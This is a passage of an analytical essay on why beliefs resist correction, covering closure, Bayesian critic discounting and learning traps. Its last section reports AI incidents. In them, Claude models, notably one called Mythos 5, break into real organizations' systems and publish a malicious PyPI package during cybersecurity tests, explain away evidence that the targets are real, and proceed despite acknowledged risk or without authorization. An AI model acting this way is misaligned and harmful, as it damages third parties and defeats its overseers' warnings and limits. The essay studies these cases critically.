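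A greater need for closure should therefore make people easier to persuade before they have formed an opinion, because they want an answer and somebody is offering one, but harder to persuade afterwards. This prediction would not follow from a general theory of stubbornness. Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem found this pattern in 1993 when they asked pairs of people to discuss a legal case as jurors would and exposed some of them to noise. In the noisy conditions, participants who had enough information to form an opinion beforehand resisted persuasion more, while those who didn't gave way more easily.

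The need for closure differs from motivated reasoning toward a favored conclusion, since a tired juror may freeze on a verdict she has no wish to reach. Freezing mainly stops people from looking further, so whatever they heard first keeps its advantage, but it doesn't by itself turn criticism into support.

### Belief traps

Scheffer and colleagues try to describe beliefs with the mathematics that ecologists use for lakes and forests, where gradual pressure can cause sudden change. They call a stable state of such a system an attractor, because the system returns to it after a small disturbance. In their model, seeing more evidence for a claim strengthens a person's belief in it, and a stronger belief makes any given evidence look more favorable.

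A simple version of the model is b = tanh(k(e + cb)). Here b is the strength of the belief, from −1 for full disbelief to 1 for full belief, and e is the objective evidence, which is negative when it counts against the claim. cb is how much the existing belief shifts the person's view of the evidence, so c measures confirmation bias. tanh is an S-shaped curve, and k measures how abruptly a person switches between belief and disbelief, which Scheffer and colleagues call black-and-white thinking.

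Two stable states can exist only if k times c is greater than 1. The following table gives the belief at which each person settles. It uses invented values, with k at 2 throughout and c at 1 for strong bias and 0.4 for weak bias.

| Objective evidence | Starts as a believer, strong bias | Starts as a disbeliever, strong bias | Either start, weak bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.30 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
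| 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.80 | −0.99 | −0.82 |
| −0.30 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.86 |

Two people with strong bias can look at the same neutral evidence and settle at opposite extremes. The believer hardly responds as the evidence worsens from 0 to −0.25, then loses the belief completely at −0.30. Returning the evidence to −0.25, or even to 0, doesn't restore the belief. That takes evidence of about +0.27. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. A person with weak bias ends up at the same place whatever they believed at the start.

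According to the model, an argument that seems to fail may instead have pushed a belief closer to its tipping point without visibly changing it, so that a later conversation with a friend is enough to change it. The model also shows that a belief can be very resistant without being sealed. A completely self-insulated believer, in Napolitano's sense, would have no tipping point within the range of evidence that could normally turn up.

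Scheffer and colleagues add that a person's other beliefs and social group can also stabilize a belief. In a study they describe, dire warnings made people more skeptical of global warming if they believed that the world is basically just, presumably because the warnings threatened that belief. As more of someone's friends hold a belief, disagreeing with them becomes harder, so still more people adopt it. The same feedback can speed up a belief's collapse, because keeping the belief becomes harder once many friends have abandoned it.

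Their practical proposals are more speculative. They argue that stress encourages black-and-white thinking. So they suggest that the most effective way to prevent rigid beliefs may be to reduce poverty and other social pressures, perhaps with a universal basic income. The graphical model doesn't test that claim or measure k or c in real people. They also cite *When Prophecy Fails* as an influential early case of social support for a belief, but the records Kelly examined have since weakened that case.

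### Does self-sealing define a conspiracy theory?

Philosophers disagree about whether conspiracy theories share a flaw. Generalists think they do, while particularists think each theory should be judged on its own evidence. The answer depends largely on the definition, since in the broadest sense the accepted account of Julius Caesar's murder is a conspiracy theory, and nobody thinks it irrational. Boudry defends a moderate generalism. He reserves the term "conspiracy theory" for theories that end up needing superhumanly capable plotters, and says these deserve suspicion as a class.

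Napolitano counts a belief in a conspiracy as a conspiracy theory only if it is self-insulated. She allows that people who think conspirators have planted misleading evidence should expect to find some. But she argues that this expectation can't justify resisting all contrary evidence, and that conspiracy theories in her sense are therefore always irrational.

Particularists reply that critics shift between three meanings of "self-sealing". If it means that believers resist contrary evidence to some degree, it also applies to scientists, and the resistance can be reasonable. If it means that a believer could always invent an excuse, it applies to every theory, because any failed prediction might be due to a faulty instrument or a mistaken background assumption. The third meaning, that believers actually dismiss all contrary evidence, would be damaging, but particularists say that the evidence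 for it is mostly anecdotes about frustrating arguments, and that conspiracy theorists could tell similar anecdotes about their critics.

Philosophers also warn against giving up on a theory too soon. Brian Keeley notes that a strict demand for falsifiable theories might have ended the Watergate and Iran-Contra investigations before anyone found the conspiracies. Nina Poth and Krzysztof Dolega borrow a distinction between glorious rescues, in which a theory in trouble turns out to be right, and desperate ones, which keep adding unlikely assumptions. They concede that some glorious rescues probably looked desperate at the time.

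A related difficulty for Boudry's rule of thumb is that people disagree about how large a conspiracy would have to be. The scientist David Grimes estimated that a medical cover-up alleged by Andrew Wakefield, the discredited critic of the measles vaccine, would need at least 25,000 people. Wakefield said that five had been enough to fake the data. Grimes counted everyone employed by the major drug companies, while Wakefield left out the people who would have had to defend the five afterwards. Some of those defenders could have acted in good faith, so we can't tell from either number how implausible the plot is. The particularist objection makes the rule harder to apply, but a conspiracy theory still becomes less plausible each time its believers enlarge the conspiracy because an inquiry found nothing.

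Boudry and Napolitano have since argued, in a joint piece reprinted in Boudry (2023), *Is there anything wrong with “conspiracy theories”?*, that philosophers should drop the two labels. Either side can win the debate by choosing a suitable definition. Experiments are needed to find out how many believers are actually sealed off from criticism.

### How sealed are believers?

*Dead and Alive*, a famous 2012 study by Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton, seemed to show that some conspiracy theorists don't care whether their beliefs fit together. The researchers asked 137 students how much they agreed with theories about Princess Diana's death. The more students agreed that she had faked her death, the more they agreed that someone had murdered her. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, with the claims that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces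 raided his compound and that he was still alive. The link was no longer significant once they controlled for a general belief that the authorities were hiding something. They suggested that distrust of officials connected the contradictory ideas.

A positive correlation doesn't require anyone to believe both theories, though. Imagine 100 people who rate each theory about Diana from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Eighty reject both and give each a 1. Ten give murder a 6 and a faked death a 2, and the last ten do the reverse. The correlation across all 100 people is about 0.29, although nobody agrees with both theories. Among the 20 people who believe one of the theories, the correlation is perfectly negative.

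Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues found in *Just Dead, Not Alive* (2023) that the positive correlations between beliefs in contradictory conspiracy theories came largely from people who rejected both theories. Some people may still consider several incompatible suspicions while they make up their minds, as detectives do. But the original correlations are poor evidence that conspiracy theorists commonly accept contradictions.

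*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2024) tested more directly whether believers change their minds when given good counterevidence. Each of the 2,190 American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. One group then discussed the theory for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model instructed to change their minds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The reduction also occurred in people whose belief was deeply entrenched.

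A 20% reduction would take someone from 80 to 64 on a scale of 100, so many participants still believed their theory afterwards. But they were open to evidence, which counts against the claim that conspiracy believers are typically sealed in Napolitano's strict sense. Because the figure is an average, some participants' beliefs may not have changed at all. The people who distrust researchers most may also decline to take part in such experiments, which would leave the most sealed believers out of the sample.

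The model could answer each person's evidence, which most human critics lack the knowledge or patience to do. In a 2025 follow-up, *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that its use of facts and evidence was central to the effect. Esther Boissin and colleagues found in the same year that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so belief didn't fall merely because people regard a machine as neutral. On Nguyen's account, members of an echo chamber should be more resistant, but these experiments recruited individuals who believed conspiracy theories, some of whom may not have belonged to a group that had taught them to distrust outsiders.

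In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs.

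## Can an agent that reasons correctly still become impossible to correct?

An agent can follow the rules of probability exactly and still keep a false belief that its critics cannot correct. This can happen when the agent has to judge a claim and the claim's critic at the same time, because each objection gives it a reason to doubt both. It can also happen when the agent learns only from the options it chooses, because it gets no further results from an option it has wrongly given up. Neither case requires an emotion or a motive, such as wanting to be right or to please a group, so either could arise in any system that learns.

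### One objection, two things to doubt

In this example with invented numbers, an agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to claim H and 0.7 to its critic being reliable. A reliable critic objects with probability 0.1 if H is true and 0.9 if H is false. An unreliable critic objects with probability 0.9 either way. The table applies Bayes' rule to one objection.

| | Before the objection | Chance of an objection | Product |
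|---|---|---|---|
| H true, critic reliable | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.063 |
| H true, critic unreliable | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.243 |
| H false, critic reliable | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.063 |
| H false, critic unreliable | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.027 |

The products add up to 0.396. The two rows in which H is true make up 0.306 of that, so belief in H falls a little, from 0.9 to 0.77. The two rows in which the critic is reliable make up 0.126, so trust in the critic falls by more than half, from 0.7 to 0.32.

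Further objections barely lower the belief. Each one reduces the probability of the first row, but objections are equally likely in the other three rows, so the proportions among those three never change. However many objections arrive, the belief stays above 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07 + 0.03), or about 0.73. For a starting belief h and starting trust r, the limit is h(1 − r) / (h(1 − r) + 1 − h).

The result is very different if the agent knows the critic is reliable, or if each objection comes from a new critic whose reliability is independent of the others'. The next table shows the agent's belief in H in each case.

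| Objections | Same doubtful critic | A new doubtful critic each time | A critic the agent knows is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.001 |

The agent therefore stays stuck only if it thinks its critics all share the same fault. Someone in an echo chamber has learned to think this about outsiders, so a thousand outsiders who disagree are little more persuasive to them than one.

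The agent makes no mistake in any of this. If its starting probabilities are accurate, H is true in 73% of the cases where the same critic objects forever, so the agent is right to keep thinking H is likely. But in the other 27% H is false, and the critic can't correct the agent by objecting more.

Each objection so far has lowered belief slightly, but an objection can also raise it if the agent suspects the critic of targeting true claims. Suppose the agent's trust in the critic starts at 0.3, and it expects an untrustworthy critic to object with probability 0.9 if H is true but only 0.1 if H is false, as a determined liar might. A single objection then raises belief in H from 0.90 to 0.95 and cuts trust to 0.09. In the same way, believers in the *Protocols* could see further proof in its exposure as a forgery. An agent can reach this result without hatred or fear if its initial trust is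 low and it expects untrustworthy critics to object mainly to true claims.

### How auxiliary hypotheses absorb the blame

The critic's reliability works like the auxiliary assumptions around a scientific theory. When a prediction fails, the failure alone doesn't reveal whether the central belief or the auxiliary is false. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses probability theory to work out how a rational person should divide the blame. He takes this formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

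P(h|d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h) × P(h))

Here h is the central belief, a is the auxiliary and d is evidence that rules out only the combination of the two. P(h|d) is the probability of h after the evidence. With 0.9 for the central belief and 0.7 for the auxiliary, the formula gives 0.73, the same limit as before. The two results match because endless objections also rule out only one combination, in which H is true and the critic is reliable.

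If belief starts at 0.5 instead of 0.9, it falls to 0.23. If it starts at 0.9 but the auxiliary has a probability of 0.95, it falls to 0.31. The blame therefore falls on the auxiliary when the belief is strong and the auxiliary is weaker, but shifts back to the belief when the auxiliary is well established.

The same reasoning can lead to a discovery or to a lasting mistake. Urbain Le Verrier, who helped predict Neptune from the orbit of Uranus, later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without Vulcan.

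The formula also assumes that the replacement for the failed auxiliary predicts the awkward evidence almost perfectly. Gershman argues that people meet this condition because they expect few causes and expect those causes to operate nearly every time. In one experiment he describes, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

An excuse that explains the objections less perfectly protects the belief much less. If an unreliable critic in the first illustration objected only half the time, at random, five objections in a row would be much more likely to come from a reliable critic of a false claim than from an unreliable critic. Belief in the claim would fall to 0.17, and trust in the critic would rise to 0.82.

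Gershman and his colleagues tested whether people divide credit and blame in this way. Participants played prospectors who chose between two mines and found either gold or rocks. In one condition, they knew that a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced a mine's contents with gold. In the other, they knew that a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. People learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon condition, where the rocks could not have been planted. Overall, they also learned more from good results than from bad ones, which the cover stories don't explain.

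Gershman acknowledges that motivated reasoning could explain many of the everyday examples he collects. He also says a proper test would have to measure people's starting beliefs and assumptions independently, which nobody had done systematically. The philosopher Mandelbaum rejects the Bayesian picture and argues that people change their beliefs in ways that maintain a "psychological immune system". This dispute is about humans, and the formula still applies to any learner that starts with the required probabilities and updates them correctly.

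### Can the same evidence move two reasoners in opposite directions?

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still come to disagree more. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she becomes more confident that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white and draws the opposite conclusion.

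They then worked out which situations allow this. If people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, the evidence must move them in the same direction, however different their starting beliefs. People can move in opposite directions only if some third factor affects the evidence separately from the hypothesis, and they disagree about that factor. In the chess game, the third factor is who has the white pieces.

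Jern and his colleagues applied this to the 1979 experiment on capital punishment. In their model, a study gives the right answer 90% of the time if the experts' consensus is correct, but only half the time if it is wrong, because the experts' bias distorts the research. Two studies therefore have a 50% chance of conflicting if the consensus is wrong, but only an 18% chance if it is correct. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and 80% sure that the experts think it doesn't. Bob is equally sure of the opposite on both points. When they read two conflicting studies, each takes the conflict as a sign that the experts are wrong. Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%, while Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

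Alice and Bob can't both be right about what the experts think, so a survey of experts could correct at least one of them. The polarization the model explains may also have existed only in people's reports about themselves. Jern and colleagues claim only that the original experiment can't prove its participants irrational. They also ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities in the kinds of situation that allow divergence. Two simulated people's beliefs moved apart in about 5% to 12% of the runs, so divergence doesn't require carefully chosen numbers.

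The researchers tested the idea on 417 people recruited online, using invented diseases. Participants saw how common four diseases were among patients with certain symptoms and judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to. Then they saw two conflicting test results. For some participants, one test pointed to the more common disease in the class they favored, and the other pointed to the rarer disease in the other class. Someone reasoning correctly would doubt the second test and become more confident in their first judgment. When the researchers pointed out that both tests couldn't be accurate and asked which was more likely to be accurate, 43% of this group became more certain, compared with 22% of a control group. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain. People's beliefs shifted in the direction the theory predicts, but many individuals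 didn't follow it.

Correct reasoning limits self-sealing. The philosopher Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's current opinion must equal their best estimate of their future opinion. In the first illustration, the agent's belief in H started at 0.90. The agent expected an objection with probability 0.396, which would lower its belief to 0.77, and silence with probability 0.604, which would raise it to 0.98. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.90. An agent that would become more confident whether the critic objected or stayed silent breaks the rules of probability. Earl Warren broke them too if he would have taken both sabotage and its absence as evidence of a plot.

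Dorst thinks real people often can predict which way their opinions will move. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, he gives the example of people who sort themselves into ideologically similar groups. He concludes that the standard assumptions are too strict and that predictable polarization can be rational. Accepting his conclusion means giving up the version of rationality that the models above rely on.

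### Agents who discount those who disagree

Groups can split permanently even if everyone shares honest data. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) is partly about Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. Some doctors believe that the infection often persists after a short course of antibiotics and needs long treatment, while most attribute the lingering symptoms to earlier damage or other illnesses. Each side can read the other's research, but many in the majority regard the dissenting doctors as quacks, and many of the dissenters suspect the majority of serving industry.

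In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, 2 to 20 scientists repeatedly choose between two actions. Everyone knows that action A works half the time. Action B is better, but nobody knows that at the start, and each scientist begins by assigning a random probability between 0 and 1 to B being better. Those who think B is better try it and share their results with everyone. Those who prefer A learn nothing about B from their own work.

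A scientist who hears about a result is less sure that it really occurred the further the other scientist's belief is from her own. She updates with this rule:

new belief = q × (belief if the result occurred) + (1 − q) × (belief if it did not)

Here q is how sure she is that the result occurred. As the gap between the two scientists' beliefs grows, q falls until it equals the probability she would have given the result without the report, and then the report has no effect on her. The number m controls how quickly q falls. If m is 2, she ignores anyone whose belief differs from hers by 0.5 or more.

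Two scientists can come to ignore each other even while both are moving toward the truth. In one example, their degrees of belief in B start at 0.6 and 0.3, and the first scientist gets results that favor B. The first scientist's belief rises to 0.88, but the second discounts the results and moves only to 0.45. The gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second scientist will discount the first's next results even more.

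Without distrust, every simulated community reached a consensus, usually the correct one. With distrust, across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of communities reached the correct consensus, 10% reached the wrong one, and 50% split permanently. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the chosen settings. In a second version of the model, scientists considered a result less likely to have occurred if someone they strongly distrusted reported it. This drove the skeptics' belief in B toward zero and generally left more scientists with the false belief.

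A permanent split requires a complete loss of trust. When m is 1, everyone keeps some influence on everyone else, and the community always agrees eventually, although this takes two to three times as long on average as without distrust. O'Connor and Weatherall call their rule justifiable, because someone who has been wrong about other things may well be careless with data, but they don't claim it is fully rational.

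Removing distrust would not be safe either. O'Connor and Weatherall describe another model, by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in which one member of the community is biased and keeps producing misleading results, as the tobacco industry did. The honest scientists do much better if they can learn to give that member's evidence less weight.

### Why a trusted check works

For Lyme disease, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group of researchers to review the evidence. Both sides might listen to a group whose views are not too far from their own.

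In the first illustration, endless objections from the doubtful critic leave belief in H at 0.73 and trust in the critic at 0.19. Two adverse findings from a source that the agent knows to be reliable would cut belief in H to 0.03. They would also raise trust in the critic to 0.68, because the critic would now appear to have been right. Such a check works because the agent can't explain the findings by doubting their source, so it has to doubt H instead.

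The agent has to know that the source is reliable, though, or it can doubt the source as it doubts other critics. One way to find out is to test the source on questions with known answers. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen that would have indicated charged particles, while Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none in similar experiments. According to Gershman, Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick settled the matter by testing Pettersson's assistants when no particles could reach the screen. They still reported flashes at the same rate.

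Such a test can also restore trust. Suppose the agent asks a critic it distrusts about two claims it already knows to be true, and the critic accepts both. A reliable critic would accept both with probability 0.81, and an unreliable one with probability 0.01. The agent's trust in the critic rises from 0.19 to 0.95. Its belief in H drops from 0.73 to about 0.05, although the critic has said nothing new about H, because the agent now has to count the earlier objections it had discounted on account of their source.

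This fails if the agent suspects that the critic lies only about H. A conspiracy theorist can believe that a newspaper reports football scores accurately and lies about the government. The questions with known answers therefore have to be ones that an unreliable critic would be as likely to get wrong as H. The same problem arises when an AI system has to decide whether to defer to a human who wants to correct it.

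### Learning to avoid the evidence

Even without distrust, O'Connor and Weatherall's scientists sometimes all settled on A, the worse action. If early results with B are unlucky and everyone switches to A, nobody tries B again, and no new evidence can reveal the mistake.

This is a version of the hot stove effect. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) proposed that the effect explains why people and organizations avoid risk and resist change. Someone who burns a hand on a hot stove may never touch a stove again, and so never learn that most stoves are cold. A person who seems timid by nature may just have learned from experience.

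People who avoid whatever seems bad will discover when they were too optimistic, but not when they were too pessimistic. Suppose a weekly lecture series is good four weeks out of five, and newcomers never return if the first talk they hear is dull. Out of 100 newcomers, 20 will leave wrongly believing the series is dull, and they will miss the talks that would change their minds. If the series is instead dull four weeks out of five, 20 newcomers will mistakenly think it is good, but they will come back and soon find out that it isn't.

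Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who still choose an option they think is worse, but less often. They get less evidence about that option, so they correct an unfairly low opinion of it more slowly than an unfairly high one.

Rich and Gureckis (2015) write in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that the basic effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. They studied a more complicated version, in which people learn to ignore information they need. They asked 101 people to play a beekeeper who visits hives and decides whether to collect honey. The bees differed in four visible features, such as the number of legs and whether they had spots or stripes, which made 16 varieties. The four varieties with a particular combination of two features were dangerous. Collecting from a friendly hive earned two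 cents, collecting from a dangerous one cost ten, and avoiding a hive cost nothing.

If all the dangerous bees have stripes and double wings, a player might notice only the stripes. Half of the striped varieties are dangerous, so collecting honey from striped bees loses her four cents a hive on average. Given what she has noticed, she is right to avoid them all. She earns 16 cents for every 16 hives, which is enough to satisfy her, but she could earn 24 if she knew that striped bees with single wings are friendly. She never learns this because she avoids every striped bee.

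The experiment was designed to remove this obstacle for one of its two groups. That group always learned afterwards what a hive contained, even if they had stayed away from it, while the other group learned only if they tried to collect honey. The table shows how the two groups did after 64 hives.

| | Learned only from hives they tried | Always learned the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in a final test | 71.5% | 81.5% |
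| Choices that fit a rule with one feature | 83% | 74% |
| Named the right two features | 22.9% | 40.4% |
| Estimated share of dangerous hives (true figure 25%) | 35.8% | 28.2% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, and the other two narrowly missed significance. People who learned only from the hives they tried were less accurate mainly because they followed a rule that was too simple. If they had been guessing at random, both of the first two figures would have been lower. The two groups' average earnings did not differ significantly, partly because a few people who always learned the answer kept approaching dangerous bees anyway.

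*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a learning trap as a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. In the later experiments, only about 20% of people learned the full rule, while about 45% relied on a single feature. People kept falling into the trap even when the researchers tried several ways to help them avoid it. Rich and Gureckis argue that such traps also affect organizations, animals and machines.

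### Why forced exploration works

In their 2015 paper, Rich and Gureckis used a computer model of how people learn categories to test what the trap depends on. The model fell into the trap when it got feedback only on the options it approached and also learned which features to ignore. It avoided the trap if it always received feedback, or if the researchers switched off its ability to shift attention between features. It also avoided the trap when it received the same amount of feedback as before but on randomly chosen trials. The model therefore went wrong because its own beliefs determined which information it received, not because it received too little.

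Forced exploration breaks this connection by making a learner sometimes try an option that it thinks is bad. If each person who gave up on the good lecture series had a 1 in 20 chance each week of being made to attend, they would have about a 95% chance of attending at least one talk in 60 weeks, and most of the talks they heard would be good. The choice has to be random, or at least independent of what the learner believes, because a learner that explores only where it expects good results will keep missing its mistakes about the options it avoids.

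Children seem to explore more than adults do. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik gave preschoolers, young schoolchildren and adults a task with a learning trap. The children tried more options and learned the task's true structure better than the adults, although exploring could mean losing rewards.

Exploration can only reveal a mistake if the learner notices what the new results have in common. Even among the beekeepers who always learned the answer, most failed to name the right two features. A beekeeper who avoids all striped bees expects to lose four cents each time she tries one, so she has no reason to explore unless she considers what she might learn for later visits. When a bad result could be disastrous, trying options at random may be unacceptable, and somebody would have to find a safe copy of the situation to test them in.

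## Do AI models explain away evidence against what they have assumed?

Several language models have explained away good evidence as staged. In a harmless early case in November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's model Gemini 3 just before its release and told it that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, and it rejected the claim. When he showed it news articles and other proof, it accused him of trying to trick it with fabricated material, TechCrunch reported. Karpathy then realized that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. With the tool on, Gemini 3 looked up the date, accepted it and apologized.

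Karpathy had supplied all the evidence himself, so if the model suspected him of lying, ten articles were hardly better than one. In the same way, repeated objections from a critic we distrust barely weaken a belief. The search tool gave the model a source Karpathy didn't control, so its belief was open to evidence. Its confidence was still a mistake. People always use a model after its training data ends, often a year or more later, so a later date should not have surprised it.

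The same month, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reported that Gemini 3 often mistook ordinary requests for tests. The suspicion has some basis, since developers do test models with invented companies, documents and emails. It becomes dangerous when a model acts on something real while assuming it is a test.

### Taking the real internet for a simulation

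On July 30, the AI company Anthropic published a much fuller record of this kind of mistake in its Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of the models broke into the systems of real organizations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the network was a simulation with no internet access. But the company and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other, and the internet connection was open.

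Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) followed in September and added a fourth incident and experiments on the first three. The four models differed in what they assumed and in how they handled signs that they were wrong.

| Model | What it assumed | How it handled signs to the contrary |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Took real websites and security scanners for parts of the simulation |
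| An internal research model | It was inside a sealed copy of the internet | Tested the idea at length and misread the results, but later recognized a real company and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company taking part in the exercise | Accepted that the company was real but hardly ever asked who had given permission |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | Raised the possibility that they were unrelated in about 1% of its reasoning steps |

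Mythos 5 came closest to self-sealing. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers get their software. When it met the site's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that publishing there would be a real, unacceptable attack, but then argued itself back to the view that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's July report, its reasons were that it didn't recognize the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections and that the computers gave the year as 2026. The authorities were genuine and the year was correct. Gemini 3 also treated a true date as a sign of fabrication.

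Mythos 5 also explained away later evidence that it was on the real internet. After finding many real web domains, it described its surroundings as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' automated scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. It assumed a larger simulation each time the internet looked real, much as believers in a conspiracy assume a larger plot each time an inquiry finds nothing.

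### The same evidence, seen separately

Anthropic's researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence at all. They collected the tool outputs from the run, which are the results the model got back when it used a program or visited a site. They showed these one at a time to new instances of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. They did the same with the internal research model, using the evidence it had gathered while deciding whether its internet was real. The table compares these judgments with what each model wrote during its original run.

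| | Read as real in the run | Read as simulated in the run | Ambiguous or no view in the run | Read as real by fresh instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1% | 72% | 27% | 79% |
| Internal research model | 31% | 38% | 31% | 66% |

The fresh instances had the same weights, so the models could recognize most of the evidence. But the comparison exaggerates the bias. The fresh instances lacked the prompt, which stated that there was no internet access. A reasonable reader who had been told this would also have called more of the evidence simulated. The researchers also asked the fresh instances directly whether each output was real, while the 1% figure counts only remarks Mythos 5 made without being asked.

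The prompt less easily explains why the model's answers changed during the run. The researchers stopped the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400. The prompt had not changed, and the model had seen more signs that the internet was real. A reasoner who initially trusted the prompt should have come to doubt it more.

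Software compacted the model's context twice, replacing it with a summary when it had grown too long. The figure rose again to about 40% after the second compaction, which suggests that the conviction depended partly on the text the model had accumulated. But the figure had fallen further after the first compaction.

Mythos 5 also contradicted itself. When it conceded some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance of a real target at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% when pressed, though the question contained no new evidence about the target. Some withdrawals were to be expected, because the model's answers varied and the researchers followed up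 only on those that admitted a risk, but the model withdrew its concession eight times as often as it stopped or scaled back.

### Changing the evidence

Anthropic also used resampling, which means replaying a recorded run from a chosen point, often with the text edited, to see how the model's behavior changes. Just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of replays whether it saw signs of a real system, signs of a fake one, or neither. In one replay it wrote that the registry looked real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

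The researchers then added a single line to a tool output, stating that the machine was live on the public internet and was neither an emulation nor a replica. Unlike the certificates, this line explicitly ruled out the model's justification, and it had a much larger effect. With the line added, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

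A warning also worked less often when the model had taken more turns since it appeared. The researchers inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope and that the model should not touch any others. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing in the context, in 55% when one of its own turns followed the message, in 45% when two did, and in 40% when three did. It never stopped without the message. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The turns after the message came from a run without it, so they presumably showed the model carrying on as if the warning didn't apply. A model that continues from those turns may treat the question of whether the warning applies as already settled.

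### A model that tested its assumption

The internal research model did more to find out where it was. After the exercise's target shut down, it used about 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) testing whether its internet was real. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage site seemed to be missing, and some replies came back too quickly to be from a distant computer. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

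When asked afterwards whether it had treated the evidence unfairly, the model admitted at least some bias in every answer, and in a few it called its earlier reasoning motivated. Unlike Mythos 5, it could be talked out of its position, and in 28% of answers it said the environment was real. When the researchers replaced all the mixed evidence with clear signs of a real internet, the model read them correctly and left those targets alone, but it then always began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

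The model's pursuit of the task seems to have mattered. The researchers also ran replays with new instructions that let the model end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. In replays that started when its target went down, the model gave up within four turns every time. In those that started later, while it was testing the internet, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time.

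Opus 4.7 assumed that it had permission. In 89% of its answers it already agreed that its target was a real company, and it kept engaging with the company's system in about two thirds of replays whether or not it was given more proof of this. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, mostly reading, and a firm note from the operator stopped it completely. Before that, Opus 4.7 had said in 75% of its answers that it was authorized, but when the researchers asked who had authorized it, it always conceded that nobody had. It had the information it needed to doubt its assumption, but in replays it raised the question of authorization in its own reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

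### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In this account, the models held a false belief, perhaps reasonably, because the prompt had misinformed them. Anthropic also noted that the newest of the three, the internal research model, had stopped when it recognized a real company, which seemed to suggest that more advanced models behaved better.

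Anthropic withdrew the first claim in September and wrote that it should not have judged what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its experiments showed that Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly outside the run, and that it often carried on even after acknowledging that the target might be real. The second claim had also weakened. When Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognized the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It always backed off when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never did when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

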